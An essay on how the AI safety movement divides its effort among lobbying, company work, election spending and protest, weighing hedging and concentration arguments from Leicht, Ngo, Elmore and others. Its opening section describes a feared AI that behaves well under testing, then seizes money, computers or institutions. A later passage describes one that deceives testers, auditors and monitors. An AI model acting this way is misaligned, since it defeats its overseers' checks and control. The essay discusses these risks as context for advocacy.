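# Diversity of approaches in AI safety advocacy: the arguments and the evidence

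## The AI safety movement and the ways it tries to change things

The AI safety movement is a loose network of people and organisations that try to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Its members include researchers, civil servants, employees of AI companies, lobbyists, campaign donors and protesters. They have no common leadership, and quite a few think others in the movement are doing harm.

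The most common fear in the movement is roughly that a company will build an AI system that can pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, and that its goals will differ from the ones its makers intended. The system would behave well under testing, because its makers would otherwise change it, and later take control of money, computers or institutions, since control is useful for almost any goal. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024 about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Seven accepted some version of this story and two rejected it. Some worried about people misusing AI, or about slower damage such as extreme inequality and the gradual loss of human influence. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group with some of the most pessimistic forecasts in the field.

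### The inside game and the outside game

Advocates who play the inside game try to change an institution from within or through direct access to its decision-makers, while those who play the outside game put pressure on it through public opinion, votes, protest or the press. Whether someone is an insider depends on the institution. For example, a lobbyist with friends in parliament is an insider there but an outsider at OpenAI. Most strategies fall somewhere between the two approaches.

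People with government jobs work furthest inside the system. Horizon and Talos, two programmes that help people into policy careers, have placed people in "very relevant institutions", according to *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), by a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. Such officials usually ask for modest changes, such as one more safeguard in a regulation or more staff who can test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, hired technical staff from the leading companies to do that testing, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025).

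Others take jobs at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Seven senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they doubted that OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously enough. The argument for working at these companies, as Justen describes it in *A guide to the AI tribes*, is that only a company at the frontier can study the most advanced systems, set voluntary standards that competitors feel pressure to match, and warn governments with authority. Safety staff at the companies have asked for and received computing power for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

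CeSIA mostly gives expert advice. About 70 percent of its work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. Its requests are specific: when officials drew up an OECD questionnaire for AI companies, for example, CeSIA pressed for questions on whistleblower protection and on the point at which a model's risks become unreasonable. ControlAI, a lobbying group, instead wants a moratorium. Its staff have briefed more than 140 British lawmakers, hoping that enough of them, backed by public pressure, will force the government to act.

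Election spending happens mainly in the United States, through super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. The Public First network backs candidates of both parties who favour binding rules for frontier AI companies. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. A company that some in the movement want to stop is therefore funding the campaigning of others in it.

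Public education tries to change what voters know and care about. The Frame Fellowship trains online video creators for eight weeks (Transformer, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, 2026). 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, now suggests actions for people who cannot change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Wiblin asks them to tell friends and colleagues about their worries, post about them online and contact their elected representatives.

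PauseAI organises lawful protests for a pause, by law or international agreement, in the development of more powerful AI systems. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race protest at Anthropic's office. They demanded that the head of each AI company commit to a pause if all the others do.

The movement's most confrontational tactic is civil disobedience, which is open, non-violent law-breaking. Stop AI, a group that opposes anyone ever building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything), has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Most groups keep within the law. A hunger strike is legal but still hard to ignore. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

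### Position, demand and manner

These strategies differ in whether they work from the inside or the outside, in how much they demand (from a reporting rule to a worldwide halt), and in how cooperative or confrontational they are. People who argue about them often place them on a single scale from moderate to radical, so someone who calls a group radical may be referring to its demand, its tactics, or both.

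PauseAI is an outside group with a far-reaching demand. PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In its 2026 statement, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the organisation calls for a pause that ultimately rests on a binding treaty, and describes the pause as a way to gain time. Its tactics are much milder than its demand. It forbids its members from doing anything illegal, and its US branch tries to keep its message acceptable to both major parties.

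The kind of government adviser the CeSIA co-founder describes differs from PauseAI in position and in what they ask for. This "useful assistant" listens, works out what an official is struggling with that month, and sends a short note about it, perhaps on a subject far from catastrophic risk. Weeks later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. The adviser may then ask for a single clause that already appears in another official document and carries no political risk.

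These two cases alone would fit on a single line, with the adviser near one end and PauseAI some way along it, but other combinations would not. The same adviser could go into the same office with prepared talking points and insist on delivering them, a style that the CeSIA co-founder once used and calls the bazooka. Some insiders do talk to officials about extinction. A researcher presenting *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* asked for a worldwide treaty against superintelligence, one of the most sweeping demands there is, by going through the draft text and explaining why it would work. Stop the AI Race held a street protest for a demand that binds no company unless its rivals agree.

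In practice the scales do correlate, as the CeSIA co-founder concedes, and access explains much of the correlation. Perhaps three or four people in a government's executive branch matter for AI policy, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can end an advocate's access to all of them. Insiders who depend on a few relationships have reason to be polite and ask for little. A parliament has hundreds of members, so advocates can make many more attempts there.

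### How a closed movement became plural

The movement grew out of internet discussion in the 1990s and 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who as a young man wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible, became its best-known pessimist. His blog grew into LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking where people took the prospect of such AI seriously early on. Another part of the movement came from effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Effective altruism's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made AI risk an official area for grants in 2016 and, according to Justen, has since put more than $530 million into it.

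For most of this time, members deliberately avoided appealing to the public. They feared that attention would set off the race they wanted to prevent. Transformer concedes that this fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, written as a warning, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. A public campaign would also have drawn little interest, because most people still considered the subject science fiction.

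ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, changed the audience for AI safety advocacy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* magazine that this was not enough and that governments might have to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the letter. Later that year the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not ask for a halt, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

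Advocates who relied on expertise and access won rules in Washington and Brussels in 2023 and 2024, but politicians soon cancelled or moved to weaken some of them. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million to spend against regulation. The advocates now faced opponents with far more money, and public support looked more useful than before. Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025. MIRI's leaders, who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, went on a book tour and in February 2026 hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices.

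The new strategies are not equal in size. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that donors have left grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded one such group and is not neutral, but PauseAI, for example, reported in 2026 that its money would run out in October.

### Why people who share the fear choose differently

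Members of the movement disagree about how much danger remains once companies and governments take precautions. The CeSIA co-founder traces part of the split between insiders and outsiders to a technical belief about safeguards. Most AI regulation combines several imperfect safeguards, such as tests, audits, incident reports and legal liability. Suppose that each of four safeguards misses one dangerous system in ten. If the misses are independent, all four fail together in one case out of 10,000, and adding a fifth reduces that to one in 100,000. People who believe the misses are independent therefore have good reason to spend a year on one more reporting rule. But a capable system might deceive testers, auditors and monitors with the same skill. The safeguards would then miss the same systems, and the joint failure rate would stay near one in ten however many safeguards officials added.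 People who expect that outcome tend to want development stopped.

They also disagree about how much time they have. British campaigners formed their committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. People who expect superhuman AI within a few years cannot plan on a 20-year campaign. Among the forecasts current at the time of the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, a survey of 1,714 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, and forecasters on the website Metaculus gave 2031. A short estimate also does not settle which strategy to choose. Gates concludes that grassroots groups need money within weeks. The CeSIA co-founder has seen newcomers cite short timelines to justify pushing hard in a first meeting, and thinks that in a small circle of officials this wastes the little time there is.

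Much of this diversity comes from different theories of politics. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes two. Advocates can try to raise political interest in AI safety, either by informing decision-makers directly or by alarming the voters they answer to. Or they can treat the level of interest as fixed and write proposals that reduce AI risk while also serving something politicians already want. Wiblin strongly believes that interest can rise. He argues that politicians fear public opinion, and most of all fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, so the public could matter more than the AI companies do. The CeSIA co-founder first wrote that the general public has no power, but retracted this after noticing that child safety dominates the AI agenda in several countries mostly because voters care about it.

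Part of this dispute stems from constitutional differences, so both judgments could be right in their own countries. British prime ministers come from Parliament, so briefing its members makes sense. French AI policy depends heavily on the president's circle and on EU law, and the CeSIA co-founder would rather talk to two or three advisers than try to persuade the legislature.

### The factions in late 2026

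The AI safety movement is one of several camps in the politics of AI. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, counts six in a guide she updated just after the November 2026 US elections.

| Faction | What its members want, or how they act |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | Fast development, and one federal law that overrides state AI laws (preemption) |
| AI Safety | Binding rules for frontier AI companies, because advanced AI could be catastrophic |
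| AI Ethics | Action on present harms such as bias; influence without election spending |
| AI Populists | Less power for those who own and control AI |
| MAGA Populists | Protection from Big Tech; many of these Trump supporters have turned against data centres |
| Pragmatists | Work on the text of bills, away from campaigns |

Only the second row is the AI safety movement in the sense used here, though its members often share a target with the AI Populists. A public tracker of campaign money labels both "pro-safety", and together their super PACs spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $27.9 million from the Tech Right. But according to the September edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, "safety" means extinction risk to the AI safety movement, bias and discrimination to the ethicists, and child safety to the populist right. Many on the Tech Right think the word is a cover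 for large companies that want rules to shut out competitors. Gage also records a split inside the AI safety movement between people around MIRI, who want to shut development down, and people around Coefficient Giving and Anthropic, who do not.

### What the dispute is about

Would the risk of catastrophe be lower if the AI safety movement as a whole spread its existing people and money across strategies that differ in position, demand and manner, or if it concentrated them on the one or two that look best? The strategies in question exclude violence, which nearly all AI activists condemn.

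It also doesn't cover whether each person or group should do many things. A movement can be diverse even if each group in it does only one job, but it is uniform if every group runs the same mixture of memos, videos and marches. The CeSIA co-founder blames many failures on people who use public campaign tactics in insider work or the reverse, such as an advocate who lectures a minister's aide at a first meeting, or a public campaign with a timid demand, and recommends that people choose their role by temperament. This is an argument for specialised groups, but it doesn't settle how many kinds of group the movement needs or how much of its money each should get.

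## The case for backing several strategies under uncertainty

The usual argument for diversity treats the movement's strategies as a portfolio, a spread of bets. Investors who can't tell which company will do well buy shares in several. In the same way, a movement that can't tell whether lobbying, company safety teams or protests will reduce the danger should put people and money into all of them. This hedging argument has four premises:

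- Nobody knows which strategy will work.
- Extra money and people bring diminishing returns within any one strategy.
- The strategies fail for different reasons.
- They do little harm to each other.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the premises interact. Suppose a movement can either put all its resources into one strategy, which then has a 30 percent chance of success, or divide them equally among three, each of which then has a 20 percent chance. One success is enough. If the three strategies are independent, the failure of one gives no information about the others, and all three fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. That leaves a 48.8 percent chance that at least one succeeds, so dividing the resources is better. If the strategies are perfectly correlated, they succeed or fail together, so the chance stays at 20 percent and backing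 a single strategy is better.

| How the movement uses its resources | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Three independent strategies, 20% each | 48.8% |
| Everything on one strategy | 30% |
| Three independent strategies that interfere with each other, 10% each | 27.1% |
| Three perfectly correlated strategies, 20% each | 20% |

Spreading effort across several strategies is much better than backing only one if the strategies are independent. It is worse if the groups interfere with each other so much that each one's chance of success halves. The two approaches break even when each group's chance is about 11 percent.

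The outcomes of real strategies are partly correlated. Suppose that with probability *c* a shared cause, such as the mood of one Congress, settles all three outcomes together, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of at least one success is then 0.488 − 0.288*c*. This stays above 30 percent until *c* reaches about 0.65, so on these numbers hedging is still worthwhile when the outcomes are substantially correlated.

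Uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading resources, though. Spreading does better in the example because tripling a strategy's resources raises its chance of success only from 20 to 30 percent. With constant returns, a strategy given a third of the resources would have a 10 percent chance. Spreading would then give a 27.1 percent chance of at least one success even without interference, slightly less than concentrating, because sometimes two strategies would succeed when one was enough. The example also assumes that a failed strategy does no harm beyond using up its resources. A strategy that can backfire is less worth backing than a harmless one with the same chance of success.

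### Uncertainty and worldview diversification

There is decent evidence that advocates don't know what works. The specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* did not agree on the movement's past mistakes, although some complaints recurred, such as too much reliance on theoretical argument. In *The Flood* (2026), an essay on political spending by people worried about AI, Anton Leicht finds "no stable ask, no proven-best way to communicate it" and no obvious politician to rally around. But people can know that some strategies are bad without knowing which is best, so this uncertainty only supports choosing among the plausible ones.

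Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument about charity in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One favours health programmes for the global poor, another the welfare of farm animals, and another the prevention of global catastrophes. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview the donor finds highly plausible.

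Karnofsky takes the case against diversifying seriously. Investors diversify partly because they fear bankruptcy, but nothing comparable happens to a donor whose grants achieve nothing. A donor who cares only about the expected amount of good should therefore back the best guess, and the differences between guesses can be enormous. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against caging hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but no good if hens don't suffer in a morally relevant way.

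Karnofsky argues that diversification can still win in expected value when the donor is very uncertain and returns diminish steeply. His rough intuition was that, for causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. If a donor has ten units to divide among ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, spending one unit on each gives 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending all ten on the best one gives 2 × 5 = 10. Concentration would win only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others. If the same curve also held for AI safety strategies, tripling one strategy's resources would multiply its results by about 1.4, close to the factor of 1.5 in the invented example above.

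Karnofsky's other reasons don't all apply equally well to AI safety. He imagines people with different values agreeing, before they know who will be rich, that whoever ends up rich will spend something on everyone's priorities. This matters less among people who mostly share a goal and disagree about means. His point about option value applies directly, because a funder who has kept experienced staff in several fields can expand quickly in whichever one turns out best.

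Karnofsky limits his advice to large funders. He doesn't think diversification makes sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. A small donor who is sure that only a worldwide halt will prevent catastrophe could accept the whole argument and still give everything to PauseAI. The movement can be diverse even if each member backs only one strategy, as long as they don't all back the same one.

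### Diminishing returns and the mix in 2025

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, tried to measure the balance between research and advocacy in 2025. He classified staff at US AI governance organisations by job title, using the organisations' public websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. Managers and support staff were divided according to what their organisations did. The count left out government employees, technical alignment researchers and people whose main work was recruiting or fundraising for the field.

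Green-Lowe found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The ratio was still almost three to one after allowing for researchers who spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. He made some classifications by snap judgement and did not publish the list. His group was short of money at the time and stood to gain if donors moved towards advocacy. He also left out the group's ten staff, but counting them all as advocates would only lower the ratio to about 3.1.

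Green-Lowe argues that research has diminishing returns. The first study of a neglected problem can help a huge number of people, he says, but the 200th study of AI risk has little effect if only 60 advocates can use it. He wanted many of the researchers to retrain as advocates.

The count is weaker evidence about hedging than it first seems. Research that reduces risk only if an advocate persuades a politician to use it is part of the same strategy as the advocacy. Both steps have to work, so if each has a 50 percent chance, the strategy has a 25 percent chance. Moving people from research to advocacy would strengthen that strategy but wouldn't add another. The count also predates the election spending of 2026, which probably changed the balance of money more than the balance of staff.

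### When many groups amount to one bet

If ten independent strategies each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. That chance would be much closer to 20 percent if the strategies came from ten organisations with the same funder, staff from the same circle and the same theory of politics, since whatever defeated one would probably defeat the others.

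In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), Leicht describes how AI safety policy groups came to resemble one another. A few funders decided which organisations to start, a few recruitment programmes supplied their staff, and founders copied designs that had already worked. Leicht considers this early period astoundingly successful, since few other people took the subject seriously then. But it left many organisations with similar views that each do some research, some public communication and some lobbying. Outsiders see them as one cluster, so each group's failures hurt the others politically. His example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier AI that failed in 2024. Some groups fought hard for it, and most of the movement suffered from the backlash.

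Leicht's remedy is for groups to specialise, take up different political positions and disagree in public. A scandal at one group would then do less damage to the rest, and groups could take bigger risks. For example, a group founded in 2023 to make the case for AI safety to Donald Trump's supporters would have had valuable access after the 2024 election. If Trump had lost, only that group would have suffered. Leicht insists that the disagreement has to be real, because staged disagreement rarely convinces anyone. Opponents might lump the groups together anyway, but this would be harder if the groups had a record of criticising each other.

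The clearest thing the groups have in common is their funding. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for 13 funders. Coefficient Giving provided $409 million of the roughly $566 million listed for 2025, or about 72 percent. Its expected share for 2026 is about 54 percent, though the $1 billion behind that figure is for catastrophic risks in general, and the bulletin lists some money twice. Separate funds also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026. Jaan Tallinn is providing the other $34 million, and both men also fund Lightcone Commons, a newer fund.

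One funder can back many strategies, as Karnofsky recommends, but Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes limits to this. Some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but be a poor fit for the organisation's main donors. Right-of-centre groups benefit from having visibly right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European funders. The organisation also admits that it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and says it was glad that an independent fund had already supported some of that work.

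A dominant funder can also make its grantees more alike without asking them to change anything. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Many grantees have no other donor that could take over if Coefficient Giving left. Lewars also points to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a failed cryptocurrency exchange. The foundation was a fairly small part of the field, but its collapse did great damage. Lewars advises large donors and runs a fund, and discloses this conflict of interest.

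New funders wouldn't necessarily fix this. They might hire from the same pool of people, as Lewars acknowledges, and then reach the same conclusions. If they did judge independently, they would also make independent mistakes. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly backing a particular harmful project. The project then has a 10 percent chance of getting money if there is one funder, and about a 41 percent chance if there are five. Adding independent funders therefore raises the chance of at least one harmful grant as well as the chance of at least one success. Lewars proposes a handful of large, professional funders who compare notes, which reduces the risk of harmful grants but makes the funders less independent.

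Much of the new money will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If the shares fell, even donors with opposite views about strategy would lose money at the same time. TNW adds that the need for scrutiny would grow at that point, but this is less clear because a fall in valuations might also slow the building of more powerful systems.

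### Concentrated money and concentrated opposition

Leicht's *The Flood* applies the hedging argument to the expected wealth of AI company employees, many of whom care about safety and want to change American policy. When they look for organisations to fund, Leicht expects them to find only a handful with the political staff and reputation to use the money, and those are largely committed to a single strategy.

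The main groups oppose federal preemption of state AI laws, betting that stronger state laws and growing public concern will bring a better deal later. They have also allied with child safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never accept preemption in return for narrow rules on frontier AI. Leicht finds both choices reasonable, but warns that the better deal might never come, politicians might reject a coalition that leans left, and voters might turn against money that obviously comes from the AI safety movement. He admits to some bias, because he liked the Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft bill that the main groups rejected.

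Leicht also argues that concentrated spending creates its own opposition. If "AI safety" means a few organisations with similar donors and similar politics, opponents can easily describe it, raise money against it and run advertisements about it. They don't need to match its spending, because a scandal can cheaply undo an expensive campaign. Leicht calls this homeostasis, meaning that the system pushes back harder as one side pushes harder. Rival networks that each want to prove their money decides elections tend to spend in the same races, as two did in a New York congressional primary in 2026. He reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking a position on AI.

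Leicht wants "a roster of uncorrelated bets", including separate groups that can each appeal to a different kind of politician. A candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a donor worried about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A pro-technology moderate might accept narrow rules for frontier AI but not want to be seen with the usual supporters of regulation. A left-wing populist might want to campaign on the danger but refuse to deal with anyone connected to AI companies. No single organisation could win the trust of all three. Leicht includes groups that call for a pause among those that donors might reasonably fund.

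Leicht concedes that this approach has drawbacks. The best political operatives won't take tactical orders from safety donors, so a funder who wants them has to give up control. Safety groups would sometimes fight each other in Congress, though Leicht would welcome some of this as competition between unproven ideas. He also dislikes how it looks for rich people's money to reach every part of politics, but believes the money is coming regardless.

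The evidence for homeostasis comes from one election cycle, and Leicht gives no example of scattered political money avoiding the opposition that concentrated money provoked. He predicts that if safety money reached every camp, none would have a reason to lead the backlash. Funding every camp could also look like running a hidden network with agents in both parties, but he thinks visible disagreement between the groups would counter that suspicion.

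Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argues in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the backlash has a more general cause than political spending. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members intend. Examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favoring people who share its worries for jobs and grants, and trying to keep research or model weights from being released. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thinks the AI safety community does more than most because its members feel unusual urgency, reason in terms of consequences and focus on elites.

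Ngo argues that the world has strong defences against people who seem to be gathering power. Outsiders can't verify good intentions, so they look at who would end up with more control. His examples of these defences are criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism and the rise of a movement for fast, open AI development. He also argues that the stakes will rise as more people see that control over AI matters, and that the AI safety movement will meet opponents who are much better at power struggles.

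Ngo therefore offers a different remedy from Leicht's. He recommends work that outsiders will see as legitimate, such as informing the public or creating safeguards against concentrated power. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI, because the evidence of danger will become harder to miss. He warns against believing that it is one's job to ensure everything goes well, since people who believe this try to control others, provoke resistance and then want still more control. On his account, if twenty groups with varied politics all sought power in this way, they might all face the same distrust, which would leave them correlated despite their differences.

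In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine rejects the idea that safety advocates created their enemies. He argues that companies with money at stake were always likely to resist regulation, and that the movement's search for influence merely activated and organised that resistance. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay objected instead that American politics polarises almost any subject that becomes prominent, however cooperatively its advocates behave.

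The disagreement between Leicht and Levine depends on what opponents react to. If they react mainly to a recognisable bloc of donors, spreading the money would reduce the opposition. If they react to the prospect of costly rules, they will attack any group that comes close to getting them passed. In that case, diversity would force opponents to fight on more fronts but would not stop them from fighting. Industry's decision to fund a network against regulation is consistent with either explanation.

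### The case for concentration, and Leicht's reply

Supporters of concentration deny that returns always diminish. A bill that gets 55 Senate votes when it needs 60 changes nothing, and neither does a candidate who narrowly loses. Suppose a strategy has a 30 percent chance of success with the movement's full resources but only a 2 percent chance with a third of them. Three independent strategies at 2 percent each give a 5.9 percent chance of at least one success, far below the 30 percent chance from funding one fully. Where such thresholds exist, a diverse movement could have several campaigns that are all too small to matter.

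In Leicht's version of the opposing case, the movement should find the right source of political power and commit everything to it, with one super PAC, one strategy and one spending effort. Supporters of this view would say that Democrats will drive technology regulation, and that no Democrat can win against unions, child safety campaigners, industry and public opinion together. Donors who dislike the existing coalition, they would add, should either join it or give to another cause, such as malaria nets.

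A single demand also has advantages for a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht gives the example of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind one policy, and won. So a movement can have diverse supporters without having diverse demands. Leicht is more sceptical overall, because popular movements can't easily change their demands, which is a problem if the right AI policy changes every year. A movement with only one demand therefore has to choose it well at the start.

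Short timelines are another reason to concentrate, but only for people who are fairly confident about which strategy is best. New organisations need time to hire, test their messages and earn trust, so people who expect superhuman AI within a few years may prefer to strengthen what already works. But while a movement with decades ahead can try one strategy, learn from its failure and move to another, a movement with only one or two chances has to try several at once if it is unsure which is best.

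Leicht replies that advocates of concentration overrate what more money can do in a contested election. He describes two breakpoints in political spending: getting politicians to care about AI safety, and getting them elected. The first requires a workable policy, a message that suits a particular kind of politician, and enough support for the politician to resist industry money. He thinks that once a group has achieved this, further money mostly goes into expensive contests where the other side can respond, so it would be better to reach the first breakpoint with as many kinds of politician as possible. He notes that safety groups themselves made a similar argument against the industry's super PACs, predicting that money would matter less as voters began to care about AI.

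This reply is strong on elections but less complete on legislation, where a bill does need a majority to pass. There, Leicht argues instead that because power in Washington is divided between the parties, a bill needs support from both to reach 60 votes in the Senate, so a campaign that appeals to only one side can't win enough votes however large it grows. That argument holds for ordinary bills in the United States, but a government with a secure parliamentary majority can pass a law without the opposition, and advocates there might do better to concentrate on the governing party.

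Even Leicht's argument implies a minimum size for each bet, because a group needs enough funding to reach the first breakpoint. The number of strategies worth backing therefore depends on the budget. The sums expected from AI company shares could pay for many more credible groups than the movement has now. But a new group needs time to build a reputation in Washington, however well funded it is. Leicht wants donors to start before they can sell their shares, because he thinks organisations put together hastily in 2027 would be too brittle for the fights he expects.

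## Whether inside work and outside pressure need each other

Some advocates want a mix of strategies because they think inside work and outside pressure are complements, meaning that each makes the other more effective. They expect lobbying and protest to fail without each other. This is a stronger reason to back both than hedging, which assumes only that one of them might fail.

### How pressure and access could multiply

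Suppose a legislator could introduce a bill requiring outside tests of frontier AI models. At first she can safely ignore the subject, and acting would annoy an industry her government wants to attract. Then outsiders make the subject politically risky to ignore, through letters, protests, press coverage and the threat of lost votes. Now she wants to do something, but she has no bill and only a few weeks before attention moves on. An adviser she already trusts gives her a draft that lawyers have checked and other officials can accept, and she introduces it. She would not have used the draft without the outside pressure, but if the adviser had not supplied it, she might have made a speech, called for an inquiry or taken her text from an industry lobbyist.

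If success needs both inside work and outside pressure, and the two are independent, their chances multiply. A movement with a 50 percent chance of having a workable text ready and a 50 percent chance of creating enough pressure succeeds 25 percent of the time. A movement with an 80 percent chance of having the text and a 10 percent chance of creating the pressure succeeds only 8 percent of the time. The second movement would have the better chance if the two were a hedge, where either one is enough.

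| Movement | Inside work | Outside pressure | Chance that both succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Lopsided | 80% | 10% | 8% | 82% |

The two arguments also have different implications for where additional money should go. If the lopsided movement raises its outside chance from 10 to 20 percent, its overall chance doubles to 16 percent. Raising its inside chance from 80 to 90 percent increases its overall chance to only 9 percent. If complementarity holds, money should go to the weaker side, as long as it can still be improved affordably.

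Correlation weakens a hedge, but it helps when success requires both outside pressure and a ready text. If each is present about half the time, the movement succeeds 50 percent of the time when they always occur together, compared with 25 percent when they occur independently. Both groups therefore gain from preparing before a scandal or an accident, insiders by finishing drafts and outsiders by organising members.

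Insiders sometimes win alone, so a weaker claim is needed, that inside work and outside pressure are complements, meaning they achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose lobbying alone has a 10 percent chance of getting a law passed, protest alone has a 5 percent chance, and a movement that does neither has no chance. The two are complements if doing both gives more than a 15 percent chance. If doing both gives less than 10 percent, the protests are harming the lobbying. A proper test would compare all four situations, which few studies of social movements do.

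### The case for an outside constituency

Holly Elmore, who came to AI safety from animal advocacy and now directs PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, argued in 2023 that the movement was using only half of the available strategies. She thought ChatGPT had made public campaigning practical as well. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 76 percent of US adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence, and 82 percent said technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

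Elmore's model was the animal movement. The Humane League asks food companies for better treatment of animals and also holds protests. Members of a more confrontational group, Direct Action Everywhere, have entered factory farms at night, taken animals away and filmed the conditions. A company that turns down the Humane League may face something worse, so voluntary reform looks more attractive. Groups can also treat the same company differently at the same time. The Good Food Institute celebrated when Tyson Foods, a meat producer, invested in a start-up growing meat from cells, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media.

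Elmore expected similar gains for AI. The nonprofit ARC, which tested models for dangerous abilities, relied on AI companies for access to the models. She thought that with enough public pressure, companies would ask for such tests to quiet their critics, and politicians would find it easier to resist industry lobbyists. She saw campaigners as responsible for a law's aims and experts for its wording, so a protest could be useful without a detailed bill.

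Elmore didn't think every kind of inside work helps, though. In her account, safety jobs at AI companies can reduce the effect of outside pressure, because most people find it strange that someone would help build a technology to protect them from it. Safety staff may therefore make the danger look less serious or the movement look insincere. She also admitted that publicity could make AI risk a partisan issue. For example, if Donald Trump adopted the phrase "pause AI", many of his opponents would immediately turn against the idea.

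The animal comparison supports her argument better for smaller demands than for a pause. A food company can change its suppliers and go on selling food, but a pause would stop a frontier AI company from doing what its investors are paying for. Bad publicity might get such a company to accept outside testing but still be far too weak to make it pause.

PauseAI's 2026 argument focuses on governments. At PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament that February, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI thinks many politicians are in her situation. An expert can persuade them that the danger is real, but acting on it would use up political capital, and their voters are writing to them about other things. Better briefings can't solve this, so PauseAI wants to build a constituency of voters whom politicians can see and count.

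Maxime Fournes, one of the statement's two main writers, compares politicians to the fund managers he knew when he worked in finance. A manager who loses money in a year when everyone does keeps most clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. Taking up an unusual cause is similarly dangerous for a politician, and a visible movement makes it safer because other people already hold the same view. PauseAI borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of what makes politicians take a movement seriously: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Clumsy letters can still help, because politicians can see from their number and the effort behind them that voters care.

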